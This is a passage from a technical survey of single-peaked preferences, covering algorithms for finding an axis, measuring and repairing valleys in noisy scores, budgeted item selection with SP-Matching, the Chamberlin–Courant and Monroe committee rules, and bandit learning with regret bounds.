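Of the flats that remain, all three tenants like c least, so c must go next to a or b. Tenant 1 prefers b to c and c to a. If c were next to b, it would lie between b and d, both of which tenant 1 prefers to c, and that would be a valley. So c goes next to a. Tenants 2 and 3 prefer c to both a and b, so either position would fit their rankings. Only d and e are left, and every tenant prefers both of them to b and c, so they can go in either order. These are the same axes that the PQ-tree gave.

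Every round compares an agent's least preferred remaining option with the innermost options already placed on the left and right. If the agent prefers it to both, the agent's ranking allows it on either side. If the agent ranks it between them, it must go next to the one the agent likes less, as long as at least one other option remains.

The search fails if three different options come last in the same round, or if the agents' rankings require one option to be in two different places. The second failure can occur with only two agents. Suppose one ranks five options e, d, c, b, a from best to worst, and the other ranks them e, a, c, b, d. Then a and d go at the ends, and both agents rank b last among the rest. The first agent's ranking requires b to be next to a, and the second's requires it to be next to d, so no axis exists.

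In each round, a computer looks up every agent's lowest remaining option and makes a few comparisons, so the total time is O(Kn). This is proportional to the total length of the rankings, and any method that has to read them all needs at least that long. It is faster than the table method by roughly a factor of K. Escoffier and colleagues note that this speedup hardly matters in an ordinary election, but matters when the options are combinations of many choices and therefore very numerous.

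A profile may have many axes. If all agents have the same top k options, perhaps in different orders, reversing the stretch of the axis that holds those options creates no valley. Elkind and colleagues credit Doignon and Falmagne with showing in 1994 that such reversals produce every possible axis. The tenants share two top sets of more than one flat, {d, e} and the set of all five, which gives 2² = 4 axes. Escoffier and colleagues prove that a profile with 2^j different rankings has at most 2^(K−j) axes, so each doubling of the number of different rankings halves the maximum.

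Any of these axes works for an algorithm that relies only on contiguity, but an axis may not show the actual arrangement of the options. If one agent ranks four options b, c, a, d and another ranks them c, b, d, a, then both a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a are axes. Only on the first could both agents be ranking the options by distance along a line. On the second, the first agent would have to be to the left of the other, because the first prefers b to c and the other prefers c to b. The first would also have to be to the right, because it prefers a to d and the other prefers d to a.

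### Ties and missing comparisons

Fitzsimmons proved that finding an axis remains easy when agents may be indifferent between options. A top set can end only where an agent's ranking drops strictly, so ties produce fewer rows. If an agent ranks a first, b and c tied for second, and d last, the rows are for {a} and {a, b, c}. With these rows, the table method finds exactly the axes on which no agent has a valley.

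The stricter definitions of single-peakedness with ties need extra rows. Under both Black's definition and the single-plateaued one, b and c in this example must be on opposite sides of a. Rows for {a, b} and {a, c} ensure this by requiring b and c to both be next to a. If three options tie below the top, no axis is possible, since two of them would have to be on the same side.

Missing comparisons are harder to handle than ties. An agent who has compared only some of the options has a partial order, which may have many completions. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019) prove in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* that it is NP-complete to decide whether every agent's ranking can be completed so that all of them are single-peaked on a common axis.

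Fitzsimmons and Lackner's proof uses Betweenness, a known NP-complete problem. The input is a list of triples (a, b, c), and the task is to find an order in which b lies between a and c for every triple. For each triple, they create two agents. One prefers a and b to c, so c can't be in the middle, and the other prefers b and c to a, which rules out a and leaves b. A fast method for finding an axis from partial orders would therefore also solve Betweenness.

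The problem remains NP-complete even if one agent ranks every option. The hard part is finding the axis. If the axis is known, checking whether the rankings can fit it takes only O(K⁴n) time. The check must look for ordinary valleys and also for any agent who prefers a to b and d to c, where b and c both lie between a and d. No matter how that agent ranks b against c, the lower of the two will be in a valley between a and d.

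### How deep a valley is

Because small errors in estimated scores can create valleys, Ben-Porat and colleagues measure how far scores are from being single-peaked.

Let P(u, j) be the score recorded for agent u and item j, which may differ from the true score θ(u, j). On a given axis, the valley depth is the smallest δ ≥ 0 for which

P(u, j) ≥ min{P(u, i), P(u, l)} − δ

for every agent u and all items i, j and l such that j lies between i and l. It is how far the score of a middle item falls below the lower of the scores on its two sides, in the worst case.

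Suppose an agent gives five items, in axis order, the scores 0.2, 0.7, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.3. The only valley is at item 3, between items 2 and 4. The lower of those two items' scores is 0.7, so the depth is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05.

The depth is zero exactly when the scores are single-peaked, meaning that each agent's scores never fall before the peak and never rise after it. Such scores, like single-peaked rankings, have no valley.

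Conversely, suppose the depth is zero, and let p be an item with agent u's highest score. If i is left of j and j is left of p, the condition gives P(u, j) ≥ min{P(u, i), P(u, p)} = P(u, i), because P(u, p) is u's highest score. So u's scores never fall from left to right up to p, and by symmetry they never rise after it.

Small errors in the scores produce only shallow valleys. If the true scores are single-peaked and every recorded score is within ε of the true one, the recorded scores have a valley depth of at most 2ε on the true axis. In the worst case, the middle score is too low by ε and both outer scores are too high by ε.

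### Repairing the scores

Once the axis is known, the valleys are easy to fill in. For each agent, let p be the item with the highest score. Going from the left end of the axis towards p, we replace each score with the highest score so far, then do the same from the right end. The new scores never fall before p and never rise after it, so they are single-peaked.

No score changes by more than the valley depth δ. To see this, suppose the repair raises the score of an item k to the left of p. The new score is that of some item i further left. Since k lies between i and p, the definition of valley depth gives

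P(u, k) ≥ min{P(u, i), P(u, p)} − δ = P(u, i) − δ.

So the increase, P(u, i) − P(u, k), is at most δ. The same argument applies to the right of p. In the example, p is item 4, and the highest of the first three scores is 0.7. The repair raises the third score from 0.65 to 0.7 and leaves the others unchanged, giving 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.3. For n agents and K items, the repair takes O(nK) time.

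Subtracting δ/2 from every score then halves the largest change. In the example, every score ends up 0.025 away from where it began. No single-peaked scores on this axis can be closer to the original scores than δ/2, because scores within γ of single-peaked ones have a valley depth of at most 2γ. Valley depth is therefore exactly twice the distance to the nearest single-peaked scores on the same axis, where distance means the largest change to any score.

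### Finding an axis from inexact scores

The repair needs an axis, and inexact scores may not reveal the true one. Ben-Porat and colleagues solve this with a procedure called Extract-Order, which ignores differences that could be due to error. It takes the scores and an error bound ε, and works as follows:

1. For each agent, sort the items from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Wherever one score exceeds the next by more than 2ε, require all the items above this gap to form an unbroken stretch of the axis.
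3. Put all these requirements into a PQ-tree, and return any order that satisfies them. If there is none, report failure.

In the example, the sorted scores are 0.75 for item 4, 0.7 for item 2, 0.65 for item 3, 0.3 for item 5 and 0.2 for item 1. The gaps are 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.1. If ε is 0.03, only gaps above 0.06 count, so the procedure requires the blocks {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. Unlike the exact ranking, it doesn't require items 2 and 4 to be neighbours, so it allows the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Of the 120 possible orders, 24 satisfy both requirements.

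The threshold is 2ε because two scores can each be wrong by ε. Suppose the true scores are single-peaked and every recorded score is within ε of the true one. If an agent's recorded scores have a gap of more than 2ε, the agent truly prefers every item above the gap to every item below it. By contiguity, the items above the gap are consecutive on the true axis. The true axis therefore meets every requirement, so the procedure can't fail.

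The recorded scores have a valley depth of at most 2Kε on any axis the procedure returns, even if it returns a different one. To prove this, take an agent u and three items i, j and l, with j between i and l on the returned axis. If j scores at least as much as one of the others, there is no valley. Otherwise, suppose i has the lower of the two outer scores, and go down the agent's sorted list from i to j. If the score dropped by more than 2ε between two consecutive items, the items above the drop would include i and l but not j. The procedure would have required those items to form an unbroken stretch of the axis, which is impossible with j between i and l. So each drop is at most 2ε, and since there are fewer than K drops, P(u, i) − P(u, j) is at most 2Kε.

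For the example, the bound is 2 × 5 × 0.03 = 0.3, far more than the actual depth of 0.05. Since l is above i in the list, there are at most K − 2 steps from i to j, which lowers the bound to 0.18. The depth can reach this bound. If an agent's scores are 0.50, 0.44, 0.38, 0.32 and 0.26, no gap between consecutive scores exceeds 0.06, so the procedure imposes no constraints and could put the worst item between the best two, giving a depth of 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18. The guarantee therefore has to get weaker as the number of items grows, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

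With many items, the scores must therefore be accurate for the guarantee to be useful. With 20 items, the 2Kε bound guarantees a depth of at most 0.1 only if every score is within 0.0025 of its true value. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the procedure in a learning algorithm that can reduce the error by collecting more data. Extract-Order takes O(nK²) time, since each agent adds at most K − 1 requirements and each requirement takes O(K) time to process.

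The procedure is also useful when preferences are not truly single-peaked. Increasing ε removes requirements and never adds any, so one can use binary search to look for the smallest ε at which the procedure succeeds. Let γ be the distance from the recorded scores to the nearest single-peaked ones on any axis. The procedure always succeeds at ε = γ, so the search ends at γ or below, up to rounding, with a valley depth of at most 2Kγ. The smallest depth possible on any axis is 2γ. The search therefore finds, in polynomial time, an axis whose valley depth is at most K times the smallest possible, up to rounding.

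### The nearest single-peaked profile

For rankings, most of the many measures of distance from single-peakedness are hard to compute. Escoffier and colleagues suggested counting the fewest agents or the fewest options that one must remove to make a profile single-peaked. Other researchers have counted swaps of neighbouring options or looked for groups of agents with different axes. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a given number of changes is enough when the axis is unknown.

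| Permitted change | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Remove agents | NP-complete |
| Remove the same options from every ranking | Polynomial time |
| Remove a few options from each ranking, chosen separately | NP-complete |
| Swap neighbouring options in the rankings | NP-complete |
| Split the agents into two groups, each with its own axis | Polynomial time |
| Split the agents into three or more such groups | NP-complete |
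| Merge options that every agent ranks next to one another | Polynomial time |

*Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) traces the idea of removing agents, often called mavericks, to work by Conitzer in 2009. Finding the fewest agents to remove is hard because any network of points and lines can be turned into a case of this problem. Each point becomes an agent, and each line adds three options. The agents at the two ends of the line each rank a different one of these last among the three, and everyone else ranks the third one last. Any axis puts one of the three between the other two, and an agent with single-peaked preferences can't rank that one last of the three, so no axis fits everybody. One must remove an agent at one end of the line or everyone except those two. Removing only a few agents therefore means choosing a few points that touch every line, which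 is the NP-complete problem vertex cover.

An approximate answer is easier to find. Elkind and colleagues list a polynomial-time method that never removes more than twice as many agents as necessary.

Finding the fewest options to remove takes only O(K³n) time. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) finds the opposite pattern for single-crossing profiles, in which the agents are ordered rather than the options. For these profiles, finding the fewest agents to remove is easy, but finding the fewest options to remove is NP-hard.

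If the axis is known, all the distances in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* take polynomial time to compute. To make a profile single-peaked by removing agents, for example, one removes everyone who has a valley on the axis. To do it by removing as few options as possible, one can work from left to right and record, for each pair of options, the largest valley-free set that ends with that pair. Adding another option requires checking only the last three options, because with strict rankings any valley implies a valley among three neighbouring options.

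These hardness results are consistent with the guarantee for Extract-Order. They concern finding the exact minimum number of changes to rankings, where reversing a near-tie counts as much as reversing a strong preference. Extract-Order instead limits the size of the changes to scores, and its answer may be K times worse than the best.

A nearly single-peaked profile doesn't always keep the computational advantages of an exactly single-peaked one. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* describes earlier results showing that interfering with an approval vote by control remains easy to compute if the distance from single-peakedness is bounded by a constant. It also describes results showing that manipulation under the veto rule, where each voter gives a point to everyone except their last choice, can be NP-hard in nearly single-peaked electorates, as it is in general.

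### Real rankings

In a large group, a single voter whose ranking doesn't fit the common order can make a profile fail the exact test, so in practice it matters more how far the profile is from being single-peaked. Sui and colleagues measured this distance in 2013 for two sets of ballots from Irish elections, where voters rank the candidates. They allowed a few candidates to be removed from each ballot, and the removed candidates could differ between ballots. The ballots were far from single-peaked on one line, but close to single-peaked in two dimensions, where each candidate has a position on two axes.

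The two-dimensional version is much less useful. It allows majority cycles, and Elkind and colleagues list the difficulty of recognising such preferences as an open problem.

Fitzsimmons cites another study, by Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith in 2012, which found that real voters' preferences were often not single-peaked. It used only the definition for rankings without ties, so a more permissive definition might fit more of the data. Both studies concern votes, and people may well have more regular preferences over rooms or working hours than over politicians. Ben-Porat and colleagues don't test this, because they generated single-peaked scores for their experiments.

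## Choosing which items to provide under a budget

Suppose a town has a fixed budget for opening clinics along its main street, and each resident will use the open clinic they like best. This is the shared-item model, with K items, whole-number costs c₁, …, c_K and a budget B. The U agents' scores are zero or more. The town must choose an affordable set S of items that makes welfare as high as possible. Welfare is

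Σ_u max_{k ∈ S} θ(u, k),

because each agent u takes the item in S that they score highest.

Once the town has chosen S, it is easy to work out who uses which item. Choosing S is the hard part, because 40 items can form about 1.1 trillion different sets.

### Why the problem is hard in general

In the maximum coverage problem, the input is a list of sets and a number ℓ. The task is to pick ℓ sets that together contain as many different elements as possible. A phone company faces this problem if it can afford ℓ masts and wants to reach as many villages as it can.

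Ben-Porat and colleagues turn any such problem into a budget problem. Each village becomes an agent, each mast becomes an item with a cost of 1, and the budget is ℓ. An agent scores an item 1 if the mast reaches the village and 0 otherwise, so welfare is the number of villages reached. So an algorithm that guarantees some fraction of the best possible welfare guarantees the same fraction of the best possible coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the 63% limit for the budget problem unless P = NP.

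When all items cost the same, a greedy method that repeatedly opens the item adding the most welfare achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible welfare. Suppose the best set has ℓ items. Opening all of them would close the gap between current welfare and the best possible, so at least one of them must close at least 1/ℓ of it. After ℓ steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/ℓ)^ℓ of its original size, which is less than 1/e. This argument relies on diminishing returns. A new item adds less when more items are already open, because agents who already have something good gain less from it. When costs differ, Ben-Porat and colleagues use a modified greedy method that guarantees half of the best welfare.

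Coverage is hard because the sets can overlap in any pattern, and single-peaked scores rule out many of these. Suppose there are three masts and three villages, and each village gets a signal from a different pair of masts. If the scores were single-peaked, the masts that reach each village would be next to each other on the axis. Three masts on a line form only two neighbouring pairs, so the scores in this example cannot be single-peaked.

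### Only two open items matter to each agent

Now suppose the scores are single-peaked on a known axis, with the items numbered 1 to K from left to right. Let p(u) be agent u's peak. Ben-Porat and colleagues base their algorithm on a lemma that at least one of u's best open items is either the nearest open item at or to the left of p(u) or the nearest one at or to the right. If all the open items are on one side of the peak, the nearest of them is best.

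To prove this, let j be the nearest open item at or to the left of the peak, and let i be any open item further left. Single-peaked scores never fall as we move right towards the peak, so θ(u, i) ≤ θ(u, j). The same argument works on the right. So no open item is better for u than both of these neighbours, although others may tie with them.

The better neighbour depends on the scores, not just on distance. If an agent scores items 1 to 4 as 0, 10, 9 and 8, and only items 1 and 4 are open, it prefers item 4, even though item 1 is closer to its peak at item 2. An algorithm therefore needs the scores as well as the peaks.

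The lemma is useful because, if item i is open, agents whose peaks are at i or further left have no use for anything to the right of i. The town can therefore add items from left to right, and each new item matters only to agents whose peaks lie to the right of the previous one.

### The algorithm

Ben-Porat and colleagues build on this lemma with SP-Matching, a dynamic programming algorithm. It solves small versions of the problem first, stores the answers in a table, and combines them to solve larger versions.

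Suppose i and k are open and nothing between them is. By the lemma, agents with peaks after i and up to k choose between these two items. Their total score is

G(i, k) = Σ_{u: i < p(u) ≤ k} max{θ(u, i), θ(u, k)}.

Let F(k, b) be the highest total score that agents with peaks at or to the left of k can get if k is the rightmost open item and the open items cost at most b. If i is the next open item to the left of k, then agents with peaks up to i ignore k, and the rest contribute G(i, k). Opening k leaves b − c_k for everything else. Trying every possible i gives

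F(k, b) = max [F(i, b − c_k) + G(i, k)], over all i < k with c_i + c_k ≤ b.

The algorithm covers the case where k is the only open item by adding an imaginary item 0, which costs nothing and gets a score of 0 from every agent, and setting F(0, b) = 0.

This leaves the agents whose peaks are to the right of every open item. They all take the rightmost one, so the best possible welfare is

max_k [F(k, B) + Σ_{u: p(u) > k} θ(u, k)].

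By recording which i gave each maximum, the algorithm can trace back which items to open.

### An example

Suppose the budget is 3 and the costs and scores are as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Each agent's peak is the item with the same number. SP-Matching fills in the next table row by row. A dash means that b is too small to pay for the item.

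| Rightmost open item k | F(k, 1) | F(k, 2) | F(k, 3) | Agents with peaks further right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| 3 | – | 17 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| 4 | 17 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 26 |

For example, F(3, 3) is 22. If only item 3 is open, agents 1 to 3 score it 2, 6 and 9, for a total of 17. Item 3 costs 2, which leaves 1 in the budget for an item further left. Item 1 is too expensive, but item 2 is affordable. Opening item 2 gives agents 1 and 2 scores of 5 and 8, so F(2, 1) = 13. Agent 3 chooses item 3, worth 9, over item 2, worth 4, which brings the total to 13 + 9 = 22. Agent 4's peak is further right, so agent 4 also takes item 3 and adds 6.

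Opening items 2 and 3 therefore gives the best total, 28. Agents 1 and 2 use item 2, and agents 3 and 4 use item 3.

A greedy method that always opens the item adding the most welfare per unit of cost does worse here. It opens item 2, which adds 19 for a cost of 1, and then item 4, which adds 7 for a cost of 1. The remaining budget of 1 is too small for item 1 or item 3, so welfare stays at 26.

### Running time and large budgets

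Computing G for every pair of items takes O(K²U) time. The table F has about KB entries, and each requires comparing at most K choices of i, so filling the table takes O(K²B) time. The total is O(K²(U + B)). For 40 items, 1,000 agents and a budget of 1,000, this is about 3.2 million steps, ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm is also useful when the scores have shallow valleys. If the valley depth is δ, filling in the valleys raises each score by at most δ and lowers none. If SP-Matching then finds the best assignment for the filled-in scores, that assignment's welfare under the original scores is at most Uδ below the best possible.

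The running time grows with the value of B rather than its number of digits. If the town prices clinics in pence instead of pounds, a budget of 10,000 becomes 1,000,000, and the table becomes 100 times larger even though the budget is only two digits longer. Computer scientists measure the size of an input by its length, so SP-Matching runs in polynomial time only when B is not too large compared with K and U. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore state their running times in terms of U, K and B.

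Single-peakedness alone can't remove this limitation, unless P = NP. Suppose each agent values only one item and scores all the others zero. These scores are single-peaked on every axis, because they are zero except at the peak. Opening an item then adds the total score of the agents who value it, whatever else is open. Each item therefore has a fixed value and a cost, and the town wants the most total value its budget allows. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when the numbers can be large.

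This case remains hard without the ties at zero. With whole-number values, one can replace the zeros with tiny scores that strictly decrease away from the peak on both sides. If the tiny scores add up to less than 1, the best set for the new scores still solves the knapsack problem.

Even with a large budget, single-peaked scores allow much better approximations than the 63% limit for general scores. The same left-to-right method can find the lowest cost of reaching each level of welfare, instead of the highest welfare for each cost. The running time then depends on the size of the scores, which rounding can reduce.

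One approximation method rounds every score down to a multiple of εM/U, where M is the highest score that any agent gives to an affordable item. The scores remain single-peaked, since rounding down never reverses the order of two scores. Each agent loses at most εM/U, so the total loss is at most εM. The best welfare is at least M, because the town could open the item that someone scores M. The loss is therefore at most a fraction ε of the best welfare. The method considers at most about U²/ε welfare levels, so it takes O(K²U²/ε) time. Setting ε = 0.01 guarantees 99% of the best welfare in polynomial time, however many digits the budget has.

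### Equal costs and the Chamberlin–Courant rule

If every item costs 1, the budget limits the number of open items and never needs to exceed K. SP-Matching then takes O(K²(U + K)) time, so large numbers no longer make the problem difficult.

This special case is a voting rule that Chamberlin and Courant proposed in 1983 for electing representative committees. The items are candidates, the agents are voters, and the open set is a committee with s seats. Each voter is represented by the committee member they like best, and the rule elects the committee with the highest total score. Chamberlin and Courant used Borda scores, from K − 1 points for first place down to 0 for last.

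Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, cite an example of how the choice of scores affects the result. Suppose voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and elect three representatives. Spacing the representatives equally would put them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Minimising the average distance from voters to their nearest representative puts them at about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, the midpoints of three equal groups of voters. The Chamberlin–Courant rule also chooses these midpoints if scores fall in proportion to distance.

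For general preferences, the rule is NP-hard to compute with either Borda scores or approval scores of 1 or 0. The approval version is hard because it is the maximum coverage problem.

For single-peaked preferences, Betzler and colleagues gave an O(UK²) algorithm that works for any scores consistent with the rankings. It also builds the committee from left to right. Suppose the rightmost member so far is i and the algorithm adds k, further to the right. Any voter who prefers k to i must like i at least as much as everything further left, or there would be a valley at i. So i was already that voter's best option, and the total gain from adding k is

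D(i, k) = Σ_u max{0, θ(u, k) − θ(u, i)}.

This gain depends only on i and k, not on the other members, so the algorithm can store just the best welfare for each combination of rightmost member and number of filled seats. SP-Matching is a closely related method that tracks money spent instead of seats filled.

### Faster algorithms

In *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) reduced the running time to nearly the time needed to read the scores. They treat a committee as a path along the axis that stops at each elected candidate. A step from i to k is worth D(i, k), so the best committee is the most valuable path with the required number of stops.

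The speed-up comes from a regularity in these gains. For i + 1 < k,

D(i, k) + D(i + 1, k + 1) ≥ D(i, k + 1) + D(i + 1, k).

In the example with four items, D(1, 3) + D(2, 4) = 16 + 7 = 23, while D(1, 4) + D(2, 3) = 12 + 9 = 21. This inequality, called the Monge property, means that if stopping at i + 1 before k is at least as good as stopping at i, it is also at least as good before k + 1. So as the next stop moves right, the best previous stop never has to move left, and an algorithm can skip most comparisons.

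Just computing all the gains in advance would take O(UK²) time. Sornat and colleagues instead sort the voters' data so they can look up any gain in O(log K) time. The total time is O(UK log U + K^(1+o(1))), where K^(1+o(1)) grows only slightly faster than K. With 10,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, UK² is 10 billion, while UK log U is about 130 million. The time bound holds if the axis is known or at least one voter has no ties. Otherwise, finding the axis takes O(UK²) time, which removes the speedup.

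### Other objectives and other structures

Another objective is to make the worst-off agent as well off as possible. For this, Betzler and colleagues give a greedy algorithm that checks in O(UK) time whether s items are enough to give every agent at least a certain score. By contiguity, the items that meet this standard for an agent form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The algorithm moves from left to right and opens an item whenever it is the last one in an unserved agent's stretch. Waiting until the last item does no harm, because every other unserved agent whose stretch has begun can also use it.

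Suppose the town in the example may open any two items, whatever they cost, and wants every agent to score at least 6. Only item 1 is good enough for agent 1, so the algorithm opens it. Agent 3 needs item 3, which also suits agents 2 and 4. A minimum score of 7 would require all four items.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule assumes that each voter benefits from only one member. Thiele rules, a family of approval rules, also give voters some credit for other members they approve of. For example, proportional approval voting gives a voter 1 point for the first approved member, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. Nearly all of these rules are NP-hard to compute in general, but Sornat and colleagues note that they can all be computed in polynomial time on single-peaked profiles.

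A few candidates who don't fit the axis needn't make the Chamberlin–Courant rule hard to compute. Sornat and colleagues give the example of new politicians whom voters can't yet place between left and right. Suppose removing d known candidates makes the profile single-peaked. The algorithm tries all 2^d ways of choosing which of them to elect. In each case, if a voter scores a remaining candidate below their favourite among those already elected, the algorithm raises that score to match. Raising a voter's low scores to the same level creates no dips along the axis, so the algorithm for single-peaked profiles can fill the remaining seats. This takes polynomial time if d is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Under a standard conjecture about how fast algorithms can solve logic problems, no method can replace the 2 in 2^d with a smaller number.

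Voters who don't fit the axis are harder to handle, because the algorithm can't eliminate their votes by guessing. Elkind and colleagues describe an earlier method whose running time is polynomial for any fixed number t of such voters, but the exponent grows with t. *Efficient Algorithms for Monroe and CC Rules* (2023) improves this to f(t) times a fixed polynomial, where f depends only on t.

A tree departs further from a line. According to *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (2020), the Chamberlin–Courant rule is NP-complete again on trees, even with Borda scores. An algorithm related to the one for a line still works if the tree has few leaves, but its running time is exponential in the number of leaves. However, Elkind and colleagues report that maximising the score of the worst-off voter remains easy on every tree.

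### When each item must serve an equal share

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, one member may represent thousands of voters and another only a few. Chamberlin and Courant suggested giving each member as many votes in the assembly as they have voters. Monroe rejected this in 1995 and proposed that every member have one vote and represent an equal share of the electorate. With U voters and s seats, each member represents U/s voters, rounded up or down. The same restriction makes sense for clinics that can each treat the same number of patients.

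When each committee member must represent the same number of voters, some voters can be assigned to a member they like less than another. In an example from Betzler and colleagues, four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, two rank them c, b, a, d, and there are three seats. Under Monroe's rule, a and c each represent two voters who rank them first, and b represents two voters who prefer a. Betzler and colleagues suggest a compromise that lets one candidate hold several seats, so that a would have two votes on the committee and c one.

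Monroe's rule is also harder to compute. The table shows what is known when preferences are single-peaked:

| Objective and scores | Chamberlin–Courant | Monroe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total score, approval | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Total score, Borda | Polynomial time | Listed as open in 2022 |
| Total score, any whole numbers, ties allowed | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Score of the worst-off voter | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

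The main obstacle is that an agent's item may no longer be one of the two nearest their peak. In the four-item example, suppose items 1 and 2 are open and each must serve two agents. Agents 2, 3 and 4 all prefer item 2, so one of them has to use item 1. The move is worse by 4 points for agent 2, 3 points for agent 3 and only 2 points for agent 4. The best assignment therefore gives agent 4 the item furthest from their peak, even though item 2 lies in between. If the open items are already fixed, network flow methods can find the best assignment in polynomial time, but the algorithm can no longer choose which items to open based only on the last one it opened.

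Approval scores are simpler because an agent is either satisfied or not, and each agent's approved items form an unbroken stretch. If two agents approve of the same two open items and each uses one, swapping their items leaves the total score unchanged, so we can give the left item to the agent whose stretch begins further left. Let k be the item used by the satisfied agent whose stretch begins first. After enough such swaps, every satisfied agent who uses an item to the left of k has a stretch that ends before k. The problem therefore splits at k into two smaller ones.

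Betzler and colleagues turn this observation into a dynamic program that takes O(U³K³s³) time. This is polynomial but slow, since the bound is about a trillion steps for 100 voters, 20 candidates and five seats. The same algorithm can check whether every voter can have at least a given score if we treat each voter as approving all the candidates who meet that standard.

Betzler and colleagues show that the version with arbitrary whole-number scores is NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. In that problem, there are n people and a list of three-person teams, and each person belongs to exactly three teams. The task is to decide whether some of the teams can be chosen so that each person is in exactly one chosen team.

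The proof creates an item for each of n people, an item for each team, and four agents for each person. Exactly n + n/3 items must open, so each serves exactly three of the 4n agents. One of each person's four agents accepts only that person's item, so that item must open. Each of the other three agents has a different one of the person's three teams as its peak. The scores are set so that, at the lowest possible loss, two of these three agents fill the remaining places at the person's item, and one is left over.

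The n/3 remaining open items must be teams. To avoid further loss, each team must serve three leftover agents who have it as their peak, one for each of its members. This is possible exactly when the chosen teams include every person once.

These scores are single-peaked on an axis with all the team items on the left and all the person items on the right. Each agent who favours teams has one favourite team, scores all the other teams equally, and scores the person items no higher than those other teams. The scores stay small, so this difficulty doesn't depend on large numbers as the knapsack difficulty does.

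The proof depends on ties, which Borda scores don't allow. Betzler and colleagues left the Borda case open, and Elkind and colleagues still listed it as open in 2022. For single-crossing profiles, *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates* (2013) proves that Monroe's rule is NP-hard, while the Chamberlin–Courant rule takes polynomial time. The Chamberlin–Courant rule is easier because each member's voters are consecutive in the voter order. If two voters preferred one member to another and someone between them preferred the other, the preference between those members would switch twice, which single-crossing profiles don't allow.

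## Matching when the scores are not known

SP-Matching, the left-to-right algorithm for choosing items under a budget, needs every agent's score for every item. Organisers often lack these scores. A content platform can only find out how much people like a creator's work by showing it to them, but it can estimate the scores this way through trial and error. A housing office may know how tenants rank flats but not how strongly they prefer one to another, in which case it has to choose a matching from the rankings alone.

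### Learning by trial and error

Ben-Porat and colleagues study the platform's problem over T rounds. In each round, the platform opens items that fit its budget B and assigns one to each of U agents. It then sees a noisy score between 0 and 1 for each assigned pair, and nothing for the other pairs. The scores for agent u and item k have mean θ(u, k), which stays the same in every round. Researchers call this a bandit problem and call the items arms.

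Regret is the total welfare that the platform loses by not knowing the scores from the start:

regret = T × V* − expected total score over all T rounds,

where V* is the highest welfare that any affordable assignment gives in one round. Suppose V* is 70, and the platform gets 60 a round for the first 1,000 rounds and 70 a round after that. Its regret is 10,000, however long it continues. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

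With unlimited computing time, the platform could achieve regret of order U√(KT ln T) for any scores, single-peaked or not. But the standard method solves the budget problem exactly in every round, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T for all scores. If one could, the platform could run it on scores without noise. After enough rounds, its assignments would be close to optimal on average, so the best of them would be too. That assignment would beat the 63% limit on efficiently approximating the budget problem, which holds if P ≠ NP.

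Single-peaked scores remove this obstacle, because SP-Matching solves the budget problem quickly. They don't reduce the number of trials that the platform needs.

### Why the trials are still necessary

Suppose each agent scores one item ½ + Δ and all the others ½, and the budget covers every item. These scores are single-peaked on every axis, so knowing the axis doesn't help find anyone's peak. Telling an average of ½ + Δ from an average of ½ takes about 1/Δ² trials, so searching through K items takes about K/Δ² rounds. If Δ is about √(K/T), the search takes all T rounds, and the agent loses Δ in most of them, or about √(TK) in total. Finding one agent's peak doesn't help find another's, so the regret for U agents is of order U√(TK).

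No algorithm can do better than this in the worst case, however much computing time it has. The method for general scores comes within a factor of √(ln T) of this limit, so assuming single-peakedness barely improves the worst-case guarantee.

An organiser who knows the axis and every agent's peak still has to learn which side of the peak each agent prefers. Suppose many agents share a peak that is too expensive to open, and the best plan opens the items on either side of it. Learning which of these two items each agent prefers adds regret of about √T per agent, or U√T in total.

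Ben-Porat and colleagues also state a lower bound of order √(TK) for known peaks. Their example has two agents and a budget for one item. One agent's scores are higher by Δ for every item up to and including some item i*, and the other's are higher by Δ for every item from i* onwards, so only i* suits both. This example is easier than they suppose, because the platform can find i* by binary search, trying each item repeatedly to tell whether i* is to its left or right.

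The bound still holds for a modified example, at least when T is no smaller than about K³. In the new example, the first agent's scores fall by Δ at each step to the right and the second agent's rise by Δ, so every item has the same total except i*, for which the second agent's score is raised by an extra Δ. The scores are still single-peaked, with known peaks at the two ends, but now only trials of i* itself can reveal that it is better.

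### When the axis and peaks are known

After n trials of a pair over T rounds, the pair's true score is very likely to be within √(2 ln T / n) of its average score so far. For 100,000 rounds, this margin is about 0.48 after 100 trials and 0.048 after 10,000. Adding the margin to the average gives an upper limit on the score.

A common approach to bandit problems is to act as if every score were at the upper limit of what the evidence allows. If a choice made this way turns out badly, the platform learns that the upper limit for that choice was too high. But the upper limits may not be single-peaked, in which case SP-Matching can't use them.

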